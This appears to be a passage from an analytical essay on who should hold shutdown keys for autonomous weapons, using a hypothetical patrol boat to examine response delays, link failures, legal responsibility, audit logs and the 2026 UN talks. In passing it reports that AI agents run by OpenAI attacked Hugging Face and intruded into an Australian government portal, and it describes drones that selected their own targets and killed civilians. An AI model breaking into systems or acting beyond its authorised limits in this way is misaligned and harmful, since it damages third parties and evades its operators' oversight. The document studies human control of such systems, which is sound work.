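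The biggest difference from autonomous weapons comes after launch. A permissive action link can keep a missile in its silo but cannot call it back. Test missiles carry equipment to destroy them in flight, but armed missiles reportedly do not. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding this equipment to armed missiles in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The main objection was that an enemy who learned the code could destroy the whole attack in the air, and the proposal was not adopted.

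Nuclear states have thus apparently rejected the kind of control that the patrol boats need. But their reasoning is hard to apply to the boats. A stolen destruct code could leave a country unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack, while a stolen code for boat 17 might disrupt one night's patrol. A code that stops all 40 boats is closer to the nuclear case, especially if nothing else protects the coast from a landing.

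After its shutdown, boat 17 is a better match for a nuclear weapon in storage. It lies in port with its gun locked, and the navy wants it back. The American record suggests that in a crisis the navy will ask the ministry to release the codes in advance, much as American commanders obtained the right to trigger the transfer of weapons in 1956. The ministry might agree for boats that have passed inspection, but it should refuse for boat 17 until the engineers find out why it left its area.

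## Whether a distant key holder can act in time

An official who holds the code for a stored nuclear bomb can take an hour to decide, because the bomb does no harm in the meantime. But an autonomous boat that is chasing a trawler keeps getting closer to it while the ministry's duty officer reads about the chase.

### Five delays

The time needed to stop a weapon is the sum of five delays:

T = D + R + C + S + E

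D is the time before anyone detects the problem, R is the time to report it to a key holder, and C is the time the key holder takes to decide what to do. S is the time to send the command, and E is the time the command takes to work once it arrives.

Suppose boat 17 leaves its area to chase a trawler three nautical miles away. The boat does 30 knots and the trawler 8, so the gap closes at 22 knots. The boat's gun has a range of one nautical mile, so it can open fire after about five and a half minutes (2/22 of an hour). The times in the table, in seconds, are invented but meant to be plausible.

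| Delay | Squadron commander | Ministry, phoned by the squadron | Ministry, with its own feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (D) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Report (R) | 10 | 300 | 5 |
| Decision (C) | 30 | 240 | 120 |
| Transmission (S) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect (E) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total (T) | 112 | 615 | 200 |

The squadron stops the boat with more than three minutes to spare, while a ministry that relies on a phone call is almost five minutes too late. Reporting and deciding take 88% of the ministry's time, because the squadron tries to solve the problem before calling, and the duty officer then has to ask what is going on.

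Physical distance adds almost no delay. Even a signal relayed by a satellite 36,000 kilometres up arrives in about a quarter of a second, so a faster radio would barely help the ministry. A direct feed of the boats' positions and standing permission to stop any boat outside its area would help a great deal. The duty officer would then need 3 minutes and 20 seconds, leaving two minutes to ask the squadron whether someone had sent the boat there on purpose.

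Aborting a single attack is much harder. Suppose boat 17 mistakes the trawler for a smuggler. No boundary alarm sounds because the boat is inside its area, and the only warning is a mark on the screen 20 seconds before the gun fires. A watch officer looking at that screen might notice in 5 seconds, decide in 8 and have the gun locked 2 seconds later. The ministry's officer, who has spent less time watching these boats, might need a minute to understand what the screen shows.

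The watch officer's margin is only five seconds, and it disappears if he is looking at another boat.

### How long a fault can go unnoticed

One officer who checks 40 boats in turn, spending 15 seconds on each, takes ten minutes to check them all. If a boat goes wrong, five minutes will pass on average before he looks at it. An automatic alarm can shorten this delay if the boat has crossed a line on a chart, but not if it has misidentified a ship.

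Two incidents in 2026, both involving software agents rather than weapons, show how much longer detection can take. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI learned of another intrusion, into an Australian government portal, that had happened at least six weeks earlier, on 18 June.

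If detection takes a week, the choice of key holder hardly affects the total response time. In the table, the ministry that waits for a phone call is only about eight minutes slower than the squadron.

Patrol boats are easier to track than software on a network, because they show up on radar and people can hear their guns. Key holders need the radar data, since a faulty boat may transmit the wrong position.

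Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew who was attacking. Fishermen may likewise notice boat 17 before the navy does, so the ministry should give them a radio channel or phone number that reaches its duty officer directly. Some calls will be false, possibly because an enemy wants to stop the boats, so the duty officer should check every call against radar.

### Close by and still too late

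Someone near the weapon can still make a bad decision. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The missile crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, and the missile battery had not loaded one of the codes that could have provided a second check. If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as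 its path changed.

The crew also knew less than their headquarters did. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. British investigators thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, who had followed their rules of engagement.

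In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in the war and found that the system worked largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the computer had misidentified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time (4.1 / 13.1).

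The Board recommended giving operators more control. That would also require better training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

A slow decision would probably have saved the Tornado. If an officer in a distant capital had needed to approve the launch, the call alone could have taken more than a minute. But a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the battery in that time. Under what Enemark calls green-light control, where a weapon needs approval to fire, a slow key holder prevents attacks, including necessary ones. If boat 17's gun is instead under red-light control and fires unless someone objects, a distant veto is of little use because the gun may fire before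 the objection arrives.

The US Navy's drone-boat accidents in 2025 happened in front of the people running the tests. Video of the July collision shows a second boat approaching a stalled one at high speed from starboard, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). At 30 knots, a boat covers 200 metres in 13 seconds. Boats travelling that close together need automatic collision avoidance because even an attentive operator may not have time to intervene.

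In Jeans's Reuters report on the collision, the anonymous source blamed both accidents on software as well as human error. The source also said that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software controlling them. The manufacturers and the Navy declined to comment. If the source was right, a stop command sent through the same software might have reached a boat and had no effect. The separate stop receiver described earlier would avoid this problem, though the boat would still need time to slow down.

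### When the link fails

If the link fails, a key holder's command can take hours to arrive, or never arrive. On 13 September 2009, controllers in the United States lost contact with an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and it flew towards Tajikistan. They tried repeatedly to regain control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram air base in Afghanistan, and it knocked out the drone's engine with a missile. At the last minute, the controller regained control and steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside.

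The detail about the controller comes from Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks released. The first official statement, the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, said only that a crewed aircraft had acted to bring the drone down and that nobody on the ground was hurt. *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, in Air & Space Magazine, cites a spokesman who said commanders ordered the attack only after they had tried every way to regain control. These accounts don't give the time contact was lost, so they don't show how long each step took.

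The Reaper was remotely piloted, not autonomous, but the Air Force faced the same problem the navy would have with boat 17. The drone's operators were thousands of miles away, and once the link failed, only someone nearby could stop it. A frigate with a top speed of 30 knots can't catch a patrol boat fleeing at that speed. A helicopter flying at 120 knots would gain on the boat at 90 knots and close a gap of 15 nautical miles in ten minutes.

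Sometimes nobody nearby can find the machine either. Four months before the Reaper incident, a smaller Predator drone stopped sending data to its controllers and did not return to its base in Afghanistan. The Air Force found neither the aircraft nor a crash site, according to its *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

In Ukraine, each side jams the other's signals every day. Jamming the radio link cuts off the operator, and jamming satellite navigation makes a drone lose its way. Engineers respond by making drones more autonomous. Russia's V2U drone compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. It has also become fairly common for Ukrainian drones to fly without a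 constant link, though their operators normally choose the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes one reported exception.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones used onboard AI to search an area and attack whatever they recognised as a target. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

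Kokhanovskyy's account is the main evidence for the test. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and there is no video of the attack, according to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The same report says the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to full autonomy. If their link still worked during that flight, a key holder could have recalled them, but only until they reached the search area. Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy says this is why the drones did not go into wider use. Officials have discussed relaxing the ban with defence companies.

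The evidence is better for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. According to Ukrainian officials and forensic experts:

- operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and it chose its final target itself, probably the propane tanks
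- the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator
- none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting radio signals
- a small Nvidia computer on board held unencrypted pictures of the terrain and code for recognising targets

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed one of its modules appeared in photographs of the hardware. But the reporters had photographed modules from two other drones, and the newspaper did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people. The claim that that drone chose its own target therefore rests on the Ukrainian analysis, which is detailed and plausible but comes from one side in the war.

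If it is correct, the drone had no radio receiver for an enemy to jam, so nobody, including its owner, could have stopped it by radio after launch, whether from an office in Moscow or from the next field. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that once jamming cuts a drone off, only what people did before launch still counts for liability. As with the Harpy, the people who prepare the weapon control it, in this case by loading its map and target list.

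A boat that stays at sea for weeks still needs a receiver for stop commands, because the limits set before it sailed could become wrong after a ceasefire or a change in shipping routes.

### Control at machine speed

Some researchers doubt that any human intervention can control fast machines. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, a Pentagon college, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that it is far too late to involve a person when a strike needs approval. By then, other software has positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person has few choices left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano want commanders to build their intentions into the software beforehand.

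The SYNTHComm proposal treats a machine's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast changes, or low and high frequencies. A weighting function preserves the slow parts, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and strengthens or weakens the fast reactions as conditions change. The article reports no tests of this idea and gives no example of how a programmer would turn an instruction such as "leave fishing boats alone" into a frequency.

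The argument holds for the final seconds before an attack. If boat 17 fires two seconds after selecting a target, neither the ministry nor the watch officer can intervene, so any protection for the trawler must already be on boat 17. Annett and Giordano are also right that a last-minute veto gives a commander little influence over the software's earlier choices, such as where to wait for passing ships.

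But the time a key holder has to act depends on how long Boat 17 takes to do harm, which is often much longer than its computer takes to decide. The boat may choose a target in a hundredth of a second and still need five minutes to get within range. A ceasefire due at midnight gives everyone hours to prepare.

Built-in limits can also be wrong. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was programmed with very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, covering those available anywhere in the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. British investigators said the criteria should have been much tighter, which supports Annett and Giordano. But the investigators also regretted the battery's poor communications, and the Defense Science Board wanted people to have more control over the system's main actions.

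Automatic responses can also depend on a person taking the right action at the right time. On 6 August 2021, a workstation controlling an RQ-4B surveillance drone over North Dakota locked up, so the aircraft had to fly home on a preprogrammed route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot had failed to cut a ground link before the drone reached a certain point, so the drone did not descend as planned, and it crashed in a field.

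In Zaporizhzhia, a drone reportedly failed to fly around a building and exploded near people sheltering there. Its operators had set its target before launch and could not correct it in flight.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) said that people should approve attacks and that supervisors in real-time contact with the machine should be able to override it. They admitted that this would cause some delay but thought better judgement was worth it. They are much less patient with human approval in their Breaking Defense article, which doesn't explain what an operator should do if the built-in intentions turn out to be mistaken.

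Navies can combine built-in limits with a person who has a working link. As an invented example, suppose the limits stop 90% of dangerous faults and the person stops 70% of the rest in time. Then 3% get through (0.1 × 0.3), compared with 10% without the person and 30% without the limits. These figures assume that the person is as likely to catch the faults the software misses as any others, but a bad sensor could mislead both the person and the software.

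### Which keys can sit far away

The power to abort an attack has to stay with the watch officer or a nearby ship, under rules the ministry can set in advance. If an attack is too fast even for the watch officer, the boat's software should have control, and people should inspect that software before the boat sails.

The squadron and the ministry can both hold a key to stop boat 17. Without its own feed, the ministry will usually hear about the problem too late to save the trawler, though it could still prevent the next attack.

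The keys to shut down a fleet can be held far from the weapons when the reason for the shutdown is political. Ministers know about a ceasefire before the squadron does, so the key holders can have their signatures ready before it takes effect.

If the reason is a software fault in all 40 boats, time is shorter, and a rule that two of the three holders must agree makes it shorter still. Suppose someone calls all three at once, and each answers after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of four minutes. The average wait for a given number of answers is:

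- one holder: 4 × 1/3, or 1 minute 20 seconds
- two holders: 4 × (1/3 + 1/2), or 3 minutes 20 seconds
- all three: 4 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 7 minutes 20 seconds

A few watch officers could not abort attacks by 40 boats during those minutes, so the squadron could have a separate command, usable once a night, that locks every gun for ten minutes while the boats keep sailing. In this example, two of the three key holders answer within ten minutes about 98% of the time. An enemy who stole the key for this command could stop the guns for only ten minutes, which would help a landing force far less than the hour considered earlier.

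The key for recovery can be held furthest from the weapons, provided the people signing for it can examine the engineers' evidence. If a ministry takes an extra day to approve boat 17's new software, the navy loses one night's patrol by one boat, or by 40 boats if the whole fleet is waiting for the same repair.

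## Who answers when a weapon is not stopped

Suppose boat 17 fires on a trawler and kills six fishermen before anyone stops it. Who is to blame depends partly on who held the key, because the law usually blames people for failing to act only if they could have acted.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special legal protection (as a hospital ship does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds all states. Its version of the rule requires each side to do "everything feasible"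 to call off such an attack.

The clause does not specify who must act. The ICRC's commentary applies it mainly to those carrying out the attack, who on a crewed ship would be the captain and the gunners. Boat 17 has nobody aboard, so the duty can help the fishermen only if somebody elsewhere notices the mistake and can reach a key.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. In the earlier example, a squadron commander with his own key could stop the boat in just under two minutes. If the only key is in the ministry, all he can feasibly do is ask for it. The state can't escape the duty by giving the information to one office and the key to another, because the duty binds its side as a whole. For a weapon like the Harpy, which may be impossible to recall, all the precautions have to come before launch.

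### Commanders, civilians and the state

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to show that a military commander:

- had effective control over the people who committed the crime
- knew about the crime or should have known
- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent it or have it punished

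Courts have defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish a crime. A commander without a key has less of that ability. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding from a distance.

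The law is more lenient with civilian superiors than with military commanders. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A minister who holds the key but never looks at the boats' position feed may therefore be harder to convict than an equally careless admiral. However, the military standard applies to a minister who effectively acts as a military commander.

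Another reason command responsibility fits the patrol boats badly is that it concerns crimes by people, and boat 17 can't commit one. If a software fault caused the shooting, there may be no crime for which the commander can answer as a superior. Prosecutors would have to charge him with his own failure to act. Additional Protocol I requires states to act against breaches that result when people with a duty to act fail to do so. Many countries' military laws also punish neglect of duty, even if the officer never meant anyone to die.

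The ministry's duty officer doesn't command anyone in the squadron, so command responsibility doesn't apply to him either. But many legal systems punish people who accept a job protecting others and then do nothing, such as a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown. An official who accepts the key may take on a similar duty to act. The law that gives him the key should specify when he must use it, so that a court doesn't have to work that out after people have died.

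State responsibility depends much less on who holds the key. A state answers for the conduct of both its armed forces and its ministries, so it can't avoid paying compensation by moving the key from one to the other. If a supplier holds the key, the supplier's failure to act is not normally the state's conduct, but the state still chose to send out a boat it couldn't stop. The government may also deny that an accident broke the law, and even if it pays compensation, no one goes to prison as a result.

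### Three versions of the same night

In each version boat 17 opens fire at 02:00 and the watch officer reports it a minute later.

The commander holds the key but waits until 02:10 to order a stop, because a troopship is nearby and he doesn't want to lose a boat. An immediate order would have locked the gun by 02:02. Two fishermen die before then and four afterwards. The first two deaths are a matter for those who built, tested and approved the boat. The other four are his responsibility, unless he had good reason to think the trawler was an attacker. A court would judge him on what he knew at the time, so a lookout's report of nets and a frightened crew would badly weaken that defence.

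**The ministry refuses the commander's request.** At 02:01 the commander asks the ministry to stop the boat, and at 02:05 the duty officer refuses because his screen shows the trawler as hostile. The request counts in the commander's favour, but he must also have taken the other measures within his power, such as warning the trawler by radio or sending a helicopter to disable the boat. Investigators may also ask why he sent boats into fishing grounds if exercises had shown that the ministry takes ten minutes to respond. The request told the duty officer what was happening, so he can no longer claim ignorance, though he can claim an honest mistake. If he was following a rule that no boat may be stopped during an alert, whoever wrote the rule should answer for it.

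All 40 boats in a fleet have the same fault, and two of the three key holders must sign to stop them. The ministry signs, the navy refuses and the inspectorate can't decide. The ministry has done its part, but the navy and the inspectorate must each explain why they didn't sign, because either signature would have stopped the boats.

If nobody signs, each holder can correctly argue that his signature alone would have changed nothing. When k signatures are needed, one holder's signature makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 others have signed. Under a strict test of causation, three holders who did nothing would therefore all be innocent.

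Managers of a company failed to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill, and each argued that the others would have outvoted him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1990 and held that each had to do whatever he could to bring about a recall. In 2002 it applied the same reasoning to former members of East Germany's Politburo who had done nothing to stop the shootings at the border. A law on divided keys could likewise make each holder answer for whether he signed, whatever the others did. It should protect a holder who had a sound reason to refuse. Otherwise, holders will sign every request to be safe, and wrongful shutdowns will become more common.

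### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow ruled out each candidate for blame. The programmers can't foresee everything a learning system will do, and they may have warned the buyer of this. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't have predicted the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

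Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it is unlikely to face prosecution, because international criminal law generally requires intent. The operators of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, for example, had selected a category of target, not those victims. Others reply that commanders remain liable because they decided to use the weapon and were required to take precautions first. Both sides may be right, since a careless launch can break the rules on precautions without being a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

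A shutdown key narrows the gap in responsibility. The argument that nobody is responsible is most convincing when nobody can intervene between launch and death. Once someone knows that boat 17 is shooting at fishermen and can stop it, letting it continue is a human decision. In the example of the commander who delays, the gap may cover the first two deaths but not the other four. Poor custody arrangements can reopen the gap if the commander knows what is happening but has no key, and the official with the key doesn't know.

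*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders take responsibility beforehand for weapons too fast or too slow for a person to supervise. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write directives about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" setting out what the weapon may do while it is out of contact. They would first rehearse with the weapon in simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones. It would then be fair to hold them responsible for the results, provided they decided freely, understood the likely consequences and were capable of the job.

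For boat 17, the directive might specify how long the boat can fire after losing its link, who can stop it and who has agreed to answer for each decision. If the ministry holds a key, one of its officials should sign the directive too, because the commander can't promise what the ministry will do.

Medical experience with advance care directives is a reason for caution. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, cites extensive evidence that these directives don't lead to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to the functions its commander has planned for and won't change its mind.

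Someone with little real control can also become a scapegoat because they signed. Devitt compares the commander's approval to a patient's informed consent, which isn't valid if the doctor has withheld important facts. If the navy hid boat 17's test failures from the commander who signed its directive, most of the blame should go to those who hid them.

### Recording who asked and who refused

After a shooting, the commander may claim that he asked for a stop at once, and the ministry may deny that he ever asked. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) describe records that could help settle such disputes. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want limits on military robots. The records were meant to let states prove that a person had ordered each attack, as part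 of a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but the same method would work for requests to stop.

In one proposed design, the operator's console records what the operator saw and ordered. The operator and the commander each have a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon won't work without both. A sealed device called a "glass box", whose design is public, then calculates a hash of the record, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The box stores the hash with the time of the order. The state keeps the record itself, while inspectors from an international body periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics. If someone later questions an attack, the state produces the record and the inspectors check that its hash matches the one they collected.

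A standard addition is to link the entries, so that nobody can quietly remove one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, tᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, tᵢ is its time, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Deleting the ministry's refusal would change every later hash, so the log would no longer match the hashes the inspectors had already collected.

For the night on which the ministry refused, the log might look like this. The times are invented.

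| Time | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 02:01:00 | Commander requests stop for boat 17 | Squadron console |
| 02:01:02 | Request appears on screen | Ministry console |
| 02:05:00 | Duty officer refuses: vessel assessed as hostile | Ministry console |
| 02:09:30 | Duty officer approves stop | Ministry console |
| 02:09:33 | Boat 17 receives stop and locks gun | Boat 17 |

The second line prevents an official who ignored the request from claiming it never arrived. Gubrud and Altmann would also put a glass box on the weapon to record every shot. If boat 17's box showed a shot at 02:09:50, after the gun had supposedly locked, the fault would lie with the boat, not the duty officer's final order.

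A log can't record a phone call made outside the system, and a sealed entry can still be false. The clocks have to agree, since an error of 30 seconds could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a shot. People can also lend or steal keys. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they suggest filming the operator's hands on the controls. They call their proposal a conceptual sketch and report no tests of it.

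### A mock inquiry in Britain

In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) studied how a British inquiry would assign blame if a British autonomous weapon killed a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. For this project at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they adapted the scenario from a published war game, tested it in a role-play and then used it for a mock parliamentary inquiry. They interviewed 18 experts in fields such as strategy, procurement, military law and robotics for 45 minutes to two hours each, asking who should be accountable and what an inquiry would need to know.

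In preliminary findings, Jayanti and Avin concluded that discussions of "meaningful human control" concentrate too much on the final decision to attack. People also make important choices when they decide that the armed forces need the weapon, design it, choose what operators will see, test it, buy it, deploy it and report its faults. Jayanti and Avin do not single out any of these people for blame, but want them to record the weapon's known limitations and the compromises they made, and to be trained in the law and in their own responsibilities.

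Their list of decisions should also include custody of the shutdown key. Years before boat 17 sails, someone in procurement may decide who holds the key, and that decision will determine what the commander can do on the night. When responsibility is spread so widely, each person can blame another. An inquiry can avoid this only if it can find out who made each decision, so the records matter more than the number of people who share the blame.

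The study tested the British government's position that existing arrangements are good enough for autonomous weapons through interviews about an imaginary case, so it can't show how a real inquiry would turn out. A Ministry of Defence review provides more direct evidence that Britain would have trouble investigating. In April 2026 the review found that systems for tracking and investigating civilian harm were missing, out of use or unsuited to modern war, according to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026).

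### What the international rules require

NATO's 2021 principles for the military use of AI include governability, which calls for the ability to take steps such as "disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states endorsed, contains a similar commitment. Neither is legally binding. Like Directive 3000.09, they require an ability to stop the weapon without specifying who should have that ability.

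The main treaty talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules for autonomous weapons. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a clause under which states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them automatically.

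A weapon with a timer and no radio receiver could comply because of the draft's "and/or" wording. The draft does not define "timely" or name a key holder. It calls for a responsible chain of command and control, which suggests that the armed forces would hold a key but would not prevent a ministry from holding a second one. It also requires states to have effective ways of investigating possible violations, and it rules out transferring responsibility to a machine.

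The experts changed their text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. The chair had already dropped one paragraph because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which they associated with treaties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The previous month, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits all four terms, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The loss of traceability is particularly unfortunate for anyone who wants stop requests logged.

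Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the result the following week. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary covers human judgement and control, reducing risks, and accountability, but not who should hold the means to deactivate a weapon. Several states would probably have resisted such a rule. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control. A United Nations transcript shows that before the experts adopted the text, Türkiye had insisted that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

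The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, as 163 of them had urged in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

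Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Until at least 2028, each government will probably decide for itself who can stop its weapons.

### A precedent from landmines

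International law already requires some weapons to stop working by themselves. In 1996 members of the same convention amended its protocol on mines. The rules for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery include time limits and maximum failure rates:

- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days
- each mine must have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down
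- no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail no more than 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The final standard is the same 99.9% reliability that American missile ranges require of their termination systems.

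Armies don't always achieve such figures. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that contractors clearing part of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War found far more unexploded American self-destructing mines than the advertised failure rate implied. The protocol has no inspectors to test the mines, and states could postpone compliance with these rules for up to nine years. Most countries have since joined a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

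The time limits would have to be much shorter for boats. A mine stays where it lands, but a boat doing 30 knots for 30 days would cover 21,600 nautical miles, the distance around the Earth, if it had enough fuel. An older rule, in a Hague convention of 1907, comes closer to what the patrol boats need. It requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. This is in effect an expiring authorisation, although nobody could renew it remotely at the time.

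A treaty could require that no more than 1 in 1,000 autonomous boats can still attack six hours after their last valid authorisation. States could agree on that limit without agreeing whether an admiral or a minister should hold the key, and they could test it without revealing their codes. But the limit wouldn't stop a boat while someone keeps renewing its authorisation, so national law would still have to name the person responsible for each renewal.
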